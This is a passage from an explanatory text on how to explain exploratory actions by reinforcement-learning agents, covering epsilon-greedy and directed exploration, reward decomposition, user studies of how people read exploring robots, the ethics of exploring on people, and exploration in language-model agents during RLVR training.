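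The explainer doesn't have to settle this dispute. They can accurately say that C's short record raised its chance from almost nothing to 4%, and that a random draw then selected it. A listener who feels that this leaves something out has support from Percival (1999), who argues in *The Explanation of Chance Events* that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in one sense, happen for no reason.

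The program's seed is useful for checking that the program worked properly, but for anyone not doing that, the probability is the better explanation of a pick. Computers rarely produce true chance, so someone who has the seed can work out why the pick was C and not B. However, that calculation has nothing to do with corridors or rewards, and it would have to be redone for every pick. Sober considers something similar with 1,000 draws from an urn that holds 20% green balls and 80% red. A deterministic account may need a separate physical story for each ball, while the proportions in the urn cover all the draws.

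### What existing methods report

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. It has no separate category for exploration, so anyone explaining exploratory actions has to look at what methods designed for other purposes can contribute.

*Towards Explainable NPCs* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Aha, 2018) addresses exploration directly. It describes a video-game agent that takes requests from a human supervisor. At every step, the agent reports its current goal and its plan for reaching it. When it is exploring, it reports the word "exploration" in place of a goal, along with its exploratory plan.

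The report can be trusted because the word "exploration" appears only when the plan came from the part of the program that explores. That part looks for actions that the agent has rarely taken in the presence of particular objects or conditions, while a separate part plans how to fulfil requests. A softmax agent couldn't use this scheme because it never switches between exploring and pursuing a goal.

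The agent also explores only when it has no request that it can plan for. A delivery robot of this kind would not have turned left with the parcel on board, so the nurse would have had nothing to ask about, but the robot would learn about the left corridor only between deliveries. The supervisor can't tell from the word "exploration" alone what the agent was uncertain about, though the agent's counts could supply that. Molineaux and colleagues propose to measure whether supervisors understand the agent better and make more requests that it can fulfil, but they report no results.

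A different approach records what the agent expects to happen. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that nobody can in general recover a trained agent's intended outcomes from its value estimates alone. In the paper's example, two actions lead by different routes to a reward of 2 points. Both actions have a value of 2, so nobody can tell from the values which route the agent expects to follow. An engineer who still has the agent can run it and see where it goes, but that shows what the agent does now, which may differ from what it learned to expect.

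They therefore have the agent build a "belief map" while it learns. For each action, the map contains the number of times the agent expects to visit every later state and take each action there. Whenever the agent updates a value estimate, it updates the map in the same way, so that

value estimate = sum of (expected visits to each state and action × reward there)

If the delivery robot's map for going straight on contains 40 seconds in the corridor and one delivery, the estimate is 100 − 40 = 60. Yau and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate always matches the value calculated from the map if the agent stores its estimates in a table and both the estimates and the map start at zero. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, and the researchers warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame an agent for something it did not intend.

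The map can reveal an agent's false expectation. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience stopped drawing cards early. Its map showed that it expected to go over 21 more often than a well-trained agent did, though someone watching might have attributed its early stops to caution.

Gaps in the map can be the most useful part of it for explaining an exploratory action. The robot's estimate of 50 for the left corridor was only a starting value, and a map that started at zero would show no travel time and no delivery for that corridor. The explainer should therefore not say that the robot expected a 50-second trip, because it had no expectation about the trip.

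Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how their expected results differ. This shows what the agent gave up by exploring, but not why it explored. In the version for Q-learning, a common learning method, the map also assumes that the agent will take the greedy action at every later step, so it leaves out any further exploration.

### Showing a bonus as a separate term

Reward decomposition splits each value estimate by type of reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) used six types in a strategy game, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The agent learns a separate estimate for each type and chooses the action with the highest sum. A person can then compare the separate estimates.

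If the designers make the novelty bonus one of the types, the three-action agent's choice is easy to read:

| Action | Task reward | Novelty bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

A reader of this table wouldn't conclude that the agent overrated C or had a hidden use for it. As Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agent acts on these same separate estimates, so they don't depend on someone's interpretation after training. Neither team included a bonus for novelty or curiosity among its reward types, but it is reasonable to guess that one would work as well as the others.

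The explainer still has to check when the agent learned the bonus. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that a bonus for reaching somewhere new persists in the value estimate. In the example, the bonus for C falls from 1.5 after four visits to 0.3 after 100. If the estimate is slow to reflect that drop, the agent may keep choosing C because of novelty that has worn off. The right wording is then "because C used to be unfamiliar". Designers can also reduce the weight of the bonus over time, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The explainer then needs the weight that applied when the agent learned its estimate. The same paper warns that a bonus that never fades may leave the trained agent with a worse policy.

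Exploration can also distort an agent's estimates of the task reward. The agent in the strategy game had learned to predict heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even from many actions that attacked enemies. Yet after training it seemed never to attack a friendly fort if it had any alternative. Anderson and colleagues traced this to its learning method, which estimates the value of an action assuming the agent will keep exploring. Suppose a later random pick has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a 100-point penalty. The method takes 5 points off the estimated value of every action that leads there, and the deduction can remain after the designers turn off the random picks. An explanation that quoted the estimate would then report a risk from random actions the agent no longer takes.

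### A template

A full explanation of an exploratory action starts with a sentence on how the agent chose the action, followed by six entries. The entries below explain the delivery robot's first trip down the left corridor, which took 30 seconds. The robot uses an epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1.

| Entry | If the robot is still learning | If it has stopped learning |
|---|---|---|
| What it tried | The left corridor | The left corridor |
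| What it expected | 50 points, against 60 for going straight on | The same |
| What was uncertain | Everything about the corridor; the 50 was a starting value | The same |
| What it cost | An expected 10 points, though it actually gained 10 | The same |
| What it learned | The left corridor's estimate rose from 50 to 70 | Nothing |
| Whether it will recur | It will now go left on about 95% of trips, because it expects more there | It will go left on about 5% of trips, however well they go |

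The cost entry needs both figures. If the explainer gives only the outcome, readers can mistake the robot's luck on a trip for good or bad judgment. The entry should also mention costs that the reward leaves out. For example, the robot loses a point for every second, but no points for making a patient's bed wait in the corridor.

The last two entries are the easiest to forget and matter most to the people around the robot. The turn looks the same in both columns, but the hospital benefits from it in only one of them. In the other, someone should ask why the random picks are still on. In the left column, the robot will also keep turning left, but for a new reason, so Monday's explanation will be out of date on Tuesday.

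The nurse doesn't need all of this. Lewis points out that a true explanation can still fail, for example by repeating what people already know, covering a part of the history that doesn't interest them, or including more than they can take in. For the nurse, the explainer might write: "The robot picks a corridor at random on one trip in ten, and today that took it left for the first time. The trip was ten seconds quicker than usual, so the robot will mostly go left from now on." An engineer looking for a fault would want the estimates, the value of ε and the draws.

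### An invented goal

If an epsilon-greedy agent took C because of a random draw, the explanation should say so, even though many listeners will prefer to hear that the agent took C to see whether C had improved. Lewis makes a similar point about people who think a good explanation of any event has to uncover the doings of the CIA. Telling them about the CIA has no merit if it wasn't involved, and if they suspect a plot, they should hear that there was none. Likewise, "The robot wasn't going there for anything" is real information about why the robot turned left.

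An explainer can often catch an invented goal by trying to explain an action that the agent didn't take. If the agent picked A, the explainer might say that it wanted to see whether A had improved. If the agent had picked B, the explainer could have said the same about B, so this goal doesn't explain why the agent picked A.

The goal should also imply something the explainer can check. For example, an agent that took C to learn about it should pass the disclosure test, which an epsilon-greedy agent fails.

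### A bare "it was exploring"

The opposite mistake is to say only that the agent was exploring. This may be true, and it gives the reader a little information. Lewis discusses the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Even that explanation rules out some possibilities, such as that the opium is inert and the merchants secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. Similarly, if someone has checked the log, "it was exploring" rules out both a fault and an undeclared goal, such as reaching a charger.

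Saying "the agent was exploring" becomes a problem when people say it, without checking, about any action they can't otherwise explain. They could then say it when the actual cause is a dirty sensor, an unlisted charger or a door that the robot is waiting for. One way to test whether the phrase means anything in a particular case is to ask the speaker what the agent could have done that would not have been exploring.

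The exploration rule limits which actions can be explained as exploration. An action that the agent rated highest for the task was not exploratory, however odd it looked. Exploration also can't account for more deviations than the rule produces. With three actions and ε at 0.1, the agent should depart from its greedy action in about 7 choices out of 100. If it did so 30 times, something other than exploration caused most of the deviations. The deviations should also be split evenly between the two other actions, B and C. Ten in a row would all go to C by chance only once in 1,024 times, so the engineer should then look for a different rule or a fault.

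### When the agent explores on people

The robot loses points when it explores and gains points later as a result. In other systems, exploration leaves one person worse off and benefits others. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) discuss systems that autonomously experiment on their users. They call the ethical questions urgent because these systems are reaching services that large populations depend on, such as transport. Microsoft's project page *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016) adds that such experiments can be designed to change how people behave.

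Suppose a clinic's program assigns treatments by Thompson sampling, and its records match the example from Russo and colleagues. Two treatments have been given to 1,000 patients each, and the better one helped 600. A new treatment has helped 2 of 5. About 18% of patients get the new treatment, and the program estimates that each has a 43% chance of success, compared with 60% on the better of the older two. Later patients may gain a great deal from the result of trying the new treatment, but the patient who received it may never need it again.

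If a doctor tells the patient that the program chose the new treatment because it was best for her, the doctor is inventing a goal for the program. This is much more harmful than the invented goal the nurse would hear about the robot, because it hides from the patient that she is taking part in a test. Under the template, the doctor would instead tell her that the choice was partly random, what outcome the program predicted for each treatment, how uncertain the prediction for the new one was, and who would benefit. Even an honest explanation needs to come before the treatment, while she can still refuse.

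Recommendations have lower stakes, and listeners don't want to give formal consent before every song. But the wording can still be truthful. "Recommended for you" is false when the program picked the song at random, but it can truthfully say "something different, to find out what you like" if it uses the listener's reaction. Exploration is also easier to defend here because the person who puts up with a bad song usually gets the better recommendations later.

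The exploration rule also affects who gets the worse options. Under epsilon-greedy, everyone faces the same chance of a random pick. A directed rule explores most where it has the least data. Suppose a program uses UCB1 with a separate record for each group of users, and one of its two options is worse by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a group with 100 choices, about 14 go to the worse option. In a group with 10,000, only about 62 do. A member of the small group is therefore about twenty times as likely to get the worse option. They should hear that the program tests more on people like them because it has little information about their group. Telling them "the program chose this at random" would be misleading.

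Legal requirements depend on the country and on how it classifies the test. Rules for medical research may cover a clinic that compares two drugs but not a shop that rearranges its listings, even if both use the same algorithm. The operator has to find out which rules apply before the system starts exploring, because those rules determine whether the operator needs people's consent or only has to give them an explanation.

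## Checking what people make of exploratory behaviour

The nurse will probably have come up with her own explanation for the left turn before anyone gives her one. An explainer who knows what people tend to conclude from such behaviour can correct the likely mistakes and then check whether the correction worked.

### What people say about a robot that is learning

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked people to watch an agent learn and describe what was going on. In the first study, nine people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They imagined being its teacher but couldn't step in. The researchers found four main themes in the participants' comments: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

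The second study had 34 participants and two simulated robots. One had to clean up two patches of dirt and leave the room without breaking any vases. The other had to push a box of medicine across a table to where a patient could reach it. The participants saw three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and answered questions on all four themes after each clip. In every theme, some of their answers would fit an agent that was exploring.

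| Theme | Reading that suits exploration | What one participant wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | It wants to learn about its surroundings | "Map the area out in more detail" |
| Knowledge | It doesn't know enough yet | It "does not seem to have enough knowledge" |
| Decision making | It chooses without direction | It "mostly moves at random" |
| Learning | It learns by exploring | "It learns through trial and error" |

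The first two readings almost disappeared by the last clips, when the robots' behaviour had settled. Participants' ratings of how much each robot had learned also rose with its actual progress. Some people saw no purpose at all, including one who was "not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind".

People therefore seem able to accept without help that a beginner is trying things out. The hospital's robot is a harder case because it turned left after hundreds of deliveries, by which time onlookers had probably stopped expecting it to experiment.

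Hilpert and colleagues recorded what people thought but did not measure whether they were right. The clips in the second study replayed policies saved during training, and the researchers don't say whether the robots still explored in these replays. If the robots didn't, a clumsy early move was the robot's greedy action at the time, and anyone who called it exploration was mistaken. Some participants also described a systematic search, although the standard versions of both robots' learning algorithms explore by adding randomness.

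People also credited the agents with goals nobody had given them. One person in the first study thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its reward did not include safety. In the second study, the researchers told everyone the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand, but participants still wrote that the arm was trying to place the box safely for the patient. Its reward depended only on getting the box to the target. This mistake could matter in a hospital, where someone who believes a robot puts safety first may step in front of it.

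The wording of the questions may have encouraged these answers. The first study asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the second asked what goals the robot had, which suggests that it had some.

### Movements that seem to serve no purpose

When people can't find an outside purpose for an action, they sometimes conclude that the agent wanted to perform it for its own sake. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed 128 adults a cartoon character called Tim, who jumped and slid from side to side. For 26 of them, these movements put coloured balls into matching boxes, and all 26 said he was sorting the balls. The other 102 saw him make the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 49% said he intended the movements themselves, and 32% thought of an outside goal, such as reaching something above him. Two said he had no intention, and two didn't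 know.

The goal people inferred affected what they expected next. Among those who thought Tim just wanted to move that way, 84% expected the pattern to continue. Among those who saw the same video but inferred an outside goal, only 58% did, no better than chance.

Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. When Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of the 30 viewers said the movements were his goal, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself. In the last experiment, he carried a star towards a box with a star on it. Nobody named the movements as his goal if he went straight towards the box, but between 33% and 43% did if he also jumped away from it. Schachner and Carey conclude that people infer that the movements are the goal when an action looks intentional but is an inefficient way to achieve anything else.

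The left turn meets both conditions if the nurse thinks it was deliberate. She may decide that the robot likes that corridor and expect to see it there every day. But an epsilon-greedy robot with ε at 0.1 that still rates the left corridor lower will use it on only 5% of trips. The comparison with Tim is limited because Tim had eyes, a human name and a regular routine, whereas a single turn by a plain delivery robot gives people less reason to think that the movement itself was the goal.

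### Recognising that someone wants to learn

People are fairly good at recognising when another person is acting to find something out. Kirsh and Maglio, in their Tetris study, called this kind of action an epistemic action. For *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. In each of the first four experiments, about 100 new observers watched silent videos and judged which volunteers were shaking for number and which for shape. Observers who guessed would have been right about 50% of the time.

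| Experiment | The volunteers' task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell 5 coins from 15, or a sphere from a cube | Observers were right 76.2% of the time |
| 2 | Harder versions, which 14 of 18 volunteers got wrong at least once | 65.9% |
| 3 | The box held the same 20 small cubes for both questions | 63.7% |
| 4 | As in experiment 3, but observers received only two sentences of instructions | 63.7% |
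| 5 | Observers of the videos from experiment 3 said in their own words why people were shaking the boxes | 75% mentioned seeking information |

In the second experiment, observers did better than chance even with volunteers who got both questions wrong, so the observers could recognise a failed attempt to learn. The third experiment showed that observers weren't just working out what was in the box from how it moved.

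The same team then tested whether observers can tell if someone is shaking a box to learn something or for a practical purpose. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024), in *Learning or doing?*, used 216 videos of volunteers who were trying either to learn the number, shape or size of the objects inside, or to make the objects shuffle, collide or jump. Observers could tell the two groups apart, even when they had been told only that some videos showed "learning" and others "doing". *Learning looks different from doing*, which describes four such experiments, reports that people who misidentified a task tended to confuse it with another of the same type. They could apparently see that someone was trying to learn something without knowing what it was.

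Observers can do this without seeing a human body. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, showed 110 people recordings of four simulated balls that a player dragged around a touchscreen. The player wanted to know either which of two balls was heavier or whether they attracted or repelled each other. Observers identified the player's question 60.1% of the time, again compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 66.4% of the time when the player's actions had produced good evidence on the question, and 54.3% when the actions had produced little.

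Some observers could see the position of the player's finger, while others saw only the balls and which one the player was holding. The second group was still right 58.0% of the time, although it did no better than chance when the player was comparing weights.

### Why random trials are harder to read

In these experiments, people moved differently depending on what they wanted to know. Volunteers often shook the box up and down to count the objects, and tilted it from side to side to find their shape. Players who were testing for a force held one ball close to another. A random draw does not change how an epsilon-greedy robot carries out an action. If its motors take it around the corner in the same way whether it turned left by chance, as part of a plan to learn, or because left was its greedy action, even a skilled observer could not tell the three apart from a video of the turn.

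Observers might also think an agent is seeking information when it isn't. Croom and colleagues filmed only people acting with a purpose, and the practical tasks in the follow-up also had a purpose, so the results don't show how often people would mistake random shaking for an attempt to learn.

Droop and Bramley's results suggest one way an onlooker could mistake a random action for a deliberate attempt to learn. Their observers were more likely to say that a player was comparing weights if the recording revealed little about the force. They judged what the player wanted to learn partly by what the player's actions had revealed. A robot's random trip through a little-used corridor reveals a lot about that corridor, so an onlooker could easily conclude that the robot went there to learn about it.

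The points a robot loses on the trip could strengthen this impression. *In Pursuit of Knowledge*, by Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, reports that children of four and five already judge that someone who gives up more to get information must want it more. That inference is sensible for people but fails for an epsilon-greedy robot, which, when it explores, is as likely to pick a corridor that loses it 50 points as one that loses it 5.

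Someone who watched the robot for several months would have better evidence. If it still occasionally takes a slow corridor that it already knows well, it is probably not doing so to learn about the corridor.

### What a robot's own explanation changes

Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, tested explanations of something close to an exploratory action. They filmed a small robot that a user had asked to check what was in a particular box. In some videos, the robot also looked into a box that nobody had asked about. Across three online experiments, 264 people rated the robot's competence and curiosity from 1 to 5.

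People took the extra check as a sign of curiosity, but it also made the robot seem less competent. Some described the robot as distracted. Others suspected an error, perhaps that it had reported the contents of the wrong box. In the second experiment, the robot's competence rating rose from 3.56 to 3.79 when the user's next request happened to be for the box it had already checked. A robot that never made an extra check scored 4.27.

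In the third experiment, 120 people saw the robot end the same detour in different ways.

| What the robot did | Competence | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Checked only the box it was asked about | 4.36 | 2.80 |
| Checked another box and didn't mention it | 3.42 | 3.98 |
| Reported what was in the other box | 3.53 | 4.10 |
| Said it checked the other box because it was curious | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| Said it checked the other box because it thought this would be useful to know | 3.76 | 4.23 |

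Merely reporting the contents did not reliably change the competence rating. Saying that the information would be useful helped most, but people still rated the robot that said this well below the one that did only what the user asked.

Walker and colleagues measured people's impressions of the robot, so their results don't show whether anyone understood it better. They also staged the detours for the camera, so there was no exploration rule to check an explanation against. An explainer who wanted only a high rating would say that the robot thought the information would be useful, even if the robot had chosen at random and the explanation was false.

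### Feeling sure and being right

Surveys often ask people how well they understood an explanation, but their answers can be unreliable. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people's opinions with their performance in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive, while the fourth lost points for every moment it survived.

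Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of what the agent was doing, and asked which of four goals the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
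| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A description in words of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| An image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they got just over half as many answers right with it. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on that description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. People rated the forecast of rewards lowest, but it came second for accuracy, mostly because they could recognise the agent that was trying to lose, the only one with negative rewards.

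The video may have worked best because it showed what the agent did next. An explainer could do the same for an exploratory action by showing the turn and several of the robot's later trips. The nurse would then see whether the robot went back to its usual route and whether the result of the turn changed its behaviour.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial with 70 people that measures the effects of explanations separately. Its hypotheses are that people who receive explanations will identify the causes of an agent's failures more accurately, be more satisfied with its responses, trust it more and need less mental effort.

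An accurate explanation of a robot's exploration should sometimes lower people's trust in the robot. Suppose engineers forgot to turn off a delivery robot's random choices, and a nurse learns from an explanation that one trip in twenty will take a slow corridor for no benefit. She should then trust the robot less with an urgent parcel. Anyone who measured success by higher trust would count this accurate explanation as a failure.

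### Asking for predictions

Researchers often test understanding by having people predict what the agent will do. In the user study for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read explanations of two simulated rescue robots and used them to predict each robot's next move. They separately judged whether each explanation was reasonable and whether it was helpful. The predictions show whether people can use an explanation. To find out whether it is true, researchers must also compare the predictions with what the robot does.

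Asking people to predict a single action is a poor test of whether they understand an agent that rarely explores. If the delivery robot goes straight on 95% of the time, someone who always answers "straight on" will be right 95% of the time, even without knowing that the robot explores. Asking for probabilities and scoring them trip by trip hardly helps. With the usual squared-error score, a correct forecast of 5% for the left corridor gets an average penalty of 0.0475, and a forecast of 0% gets 0.05. It would take several hundred trips to show the difference reliably.

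The explainer can better check understanding by asking how many of the robot's next 100 trips will go left and comparing the answer with its actual policy. The explainer can then ask how many would go left if the robot had already made 1,000 trips that way and still found the corridor slower. For an epsilon-greedy robot, both answers should be about five. Someone who gives a much lower number the second time probably understands that the robot explores, but thinks it does so to learn about the corridor.

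If people learn from the explanation that the robot turns left on 5% of trips, a correct answer to the first question shows only that they remember it. The second question tests whether they can apply the explanation to a new situation.

### Asking people to name the goal and the cause

Goal identification needs a change before it can test explanations of exploratory actions. All four answers in the Ms. Pacman study were goals, so a participant who thought an action served none of them would still have had to pick one. For the left turn, the choices should include "to find out about the corridor" and "for no goal". The explainer should also mix in actions that did serve a goal, because otherwise people could do well by always choosing "for no goal".

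People should also be able to tell exploration from a gamble or an error. The explainer can test this by asking how the robot would behave if something changed, since picking the right label is too easy if the explanation uses the same word. The answers below are for four possible causes of the robot's left turn at the junction.

| Cause of the turn | Might it still turn left on its last delivery? | Might it still turn left with no deadline? | Would cleaning its sensor stop these turns? |
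|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan to learn about the corridor | No | Yes | No |
| Gamble on meeting a deadline | Yes | No | No |
| Error caused by a dirty sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each cause has a different set of correct answers, and someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Wrong answers can also show where an explanation is unclear. If people who have read that the turn was a random pick say that the robot would stop on its last delivery, they are treating the turn as a plan to learn. The explanation then needs to make it clearer that the robot doesn't take the future into account.

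### A direct test

Of these experiments, only the one by Walker and colleagues compared different explanations of the same exploratory behaviour, and it did not test understanding. Researchers could run a more direct test with existing methods.

Three groups would watch the same epsilon-greedy robot turn left. The first would get no explanation, the second would get a true one written from the template for explaining an exploratory action, and the third would get a false one, that the robot wanted to see whether the left corridor was quicker. Everyone would answer the questions about changed circumstances, then rate how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the robot. With about 100 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference if 40% of one group and 60% of another answered correctly.

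The third group is the most important to include. The invented goal is short and familiar, and it makes the robot look good, so people may well prefer it to the true explanation. If they prefer it but get more of the questions wrong, a hospital that chose explanations by satisfaction ratings would choose the false one.

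## Exploratory actions in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acts as an agent when a surrounding program, the scaffold, runs the commands it writes and gives it the results. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. The agent therefore has a softmax policy over tokens, and writing a single command can take dozens of draws.

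An engineer could see that the delivery robot estimated the value of the left corridor at 50 and the other at 60. A language model doesn't normally keep a value estimate for each command it might run, so an engineer can't check in the same way whether a command was exploratory. But the engineer can find out how probable the command was and read any reason the model gave for it.

### Several attempts at each task

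After a language model has learned to predict text, its designers often train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model makes 8 or 16 attempts at each problem. The attempts differ because the model's tokens are drawn at random. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.

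Exploration comes from these draws and is undirected. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 5%, and otherwise fails. A set of eight attempts has a 94% chance of including A but only a 34% chance of including B, so in most rounds training reinforces A and not B. As A becomes more probable, B becomes less so, and once B's share falls to 2%, it has only a 15% chance of appearing in a set. The model can lose B even though B always gives the right answer.

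### How variety shrinks

Researchers track this loss with entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that models with lower entropy also give less varied answers. They traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens from attempts that scored better than average, which training reinforces.

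*Long-MDR* (2026) points out that a modest fall in entropy at each step can greatly reduce exploration over a long task. If an agent makes 50 decisions with an entropy of 0.3 each, its behaviour is as varied as a choice among e^(50 × 0.3), or about 3.3 million, equally likely paths. At an entropy of 0.2, there are about 22,000 such paths, 148 times fewer. Over five decisions, the same fall would remove only about 40% of the paths.

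Another way to measure variety is to give the model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When a model gets many attempts at a problem, even a method it rarely uses can produce a solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) credits Yue and colleagues with showing that training can raise success on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems that the model solves in many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept training a small model. They averaged their results over two sets of difficult problems.

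| | After 5 passes through the training problems | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on a single attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Some researchers have concluded from such declines that this training doesn't teach a model to do anything it couldn't already do, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues disagree. During training, their model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 earlier attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it solved more of the difficult problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. They used one set of training problems and models of one size, so larger models might behave differently.

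Designers can also prevent much of the loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues rewarded entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level, and their model became more accurate on a mathematics competition than one trained without this reward. Raising the temperature only delays the loss, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a directed method that gives a bonus for rarely seen answers, similar to the bonus in upper confidence bound rules. Someone who says a model "was trained to explore" should therefore find out which of these methods its designers used.

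### Three things an onlooker may call exploring

After training, a language-model agent can still learn within a task, because the results of its commands stay in the text it reads. When an onlooker says the agent is exploring, it could be doing any of three things.

An exploratory action could be a random draw. A command with a 3% chance at each step has a 70% chance of appearing at least once in 40 steps. Some draws also matter much more than others. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", so a single draw there can lead the agent to take a different approach.

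The agent could also be taking an epistemic action, which is an action meant to gain information about the task, such as printing a variable's value before editing the code. This may well be the most probable command at that point, in which case the agent isn't departing from its usual policy to explore.

Finally, the behaviour could be a habit left over from training. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models called external tools an average of 0.93 times per question on questions they could mostly answer without them. When training rewarded only a correct final answer, the number of calls eventually grew by 65%. Rewarding efficiency as well cut the calls by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy.

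A second cause Zeng and colleagues found is that models misjudge what they know. One model averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools. Such a call could still be an attempt to learn something, even if the model didn't need to.

The word "wait" is similarly ambiguous. Models trained by reinforcement learning often write it before they change their approach, as if they had noticed a problem. But *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) notes that researchers can also prompt a model to revise its reasoning by inserting the word themselves, so the word may trigger the change without the model having noticed anything wrong. *Reasoning with Exploration* offers some support for the view that the model has noticed a problem, since it found that self-checking tends to appear where entropy is high, meaning the model is less sure how to continue.

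### A coding agent reruns its tests

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests, which all pass. It then writes "Let me check whether anything else broke" and reruns the same tests without having changed the code.

Coding agents commonly rerun identical tests on unchanged code. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 runs by agents in four setups and found that the agents did this in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the setup. In one run, the agent ran a test eight times in the same way and kept getting the same error.

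Hu and colleagues identify three common causes of repeated test runs. The agent may not know how to run that project's tests, so its attempts keep failing. It may have lost part of the earlier output, for example because the scaffold cut it short. Or it may be stuck, repeating the same diagnosis although it already has the information it needs. An agent that reruns the tests to recover lost output is clearly seeking information, whereas a stuck agent learns nothing from rerunning them.

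There is also evidence that models take some exploratory actions out of habit. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared how often models wrote new test files on the same 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. They then told four models to write more tests or fewer. In 37% to 93% of tasks, the new instructions changed whether the models wrote tests, but the number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13, which could have been due to chance.

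Tests that don't help an agent solve the task may still give it information. In the same study, the test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check whether a result is correct. Agents seem to use many of these files to see what a program is doing.

Before choosing among the three readings, an engineer should read the agent's instructions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) warns that records of agents' runs show what the agents did but not why, and that the scaffold may cause a pattern in them. For instance, the scaffold that Chen, Peng and colleagues used recommends testing edge cases. If the engineer deletes such a line and the reruns stop, the line was at least part of the cause.

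The engineer can then restart the agent many times from the moment before the second test run. In half of these replays, the text would contain the full results of the first test run, and in the other half only the beginning of them. The table shows how often the agent might rerun the tests under each interpretation.

| Reading | Reruns in 100 replays with the results cut short | Reruns in 100 replays with the full results |
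|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 3 | 3 |
| Attempt to learn the results | 90 | 5 |
| Habit | 90 | 90 |

This is a version of the disclosure test. The remaining-choices test would be to tell the agent that it can make no more changes and doesn't have to report anything. In practice, the evidence will often be mixed. If the agent reran the tests 90 times when the results were cut short and 50 times when it saw them in full, both habit and missing information would be plausible causes.

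*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses the same kind of replay for search agents. It deletes one document from the search results at one step, keeps everything before that step identical and lets the agent continue. Because the agent's sampled outputs vary from run to run, the engineer needs many replays both with and without the document. If an outcome occurs in 90 of 100 replays with the document and 85 of 100 without it, the difference could easily be chance.

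### How well language models explore

Researchers also test language models on bandit problems, which are like the player's choice among the slot machines. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues identified ways in which models fail to explore when they haven't been trained for such problems. In the same year, Monea and colleagues found that models learn more slowly if the options don't have meaningful names.

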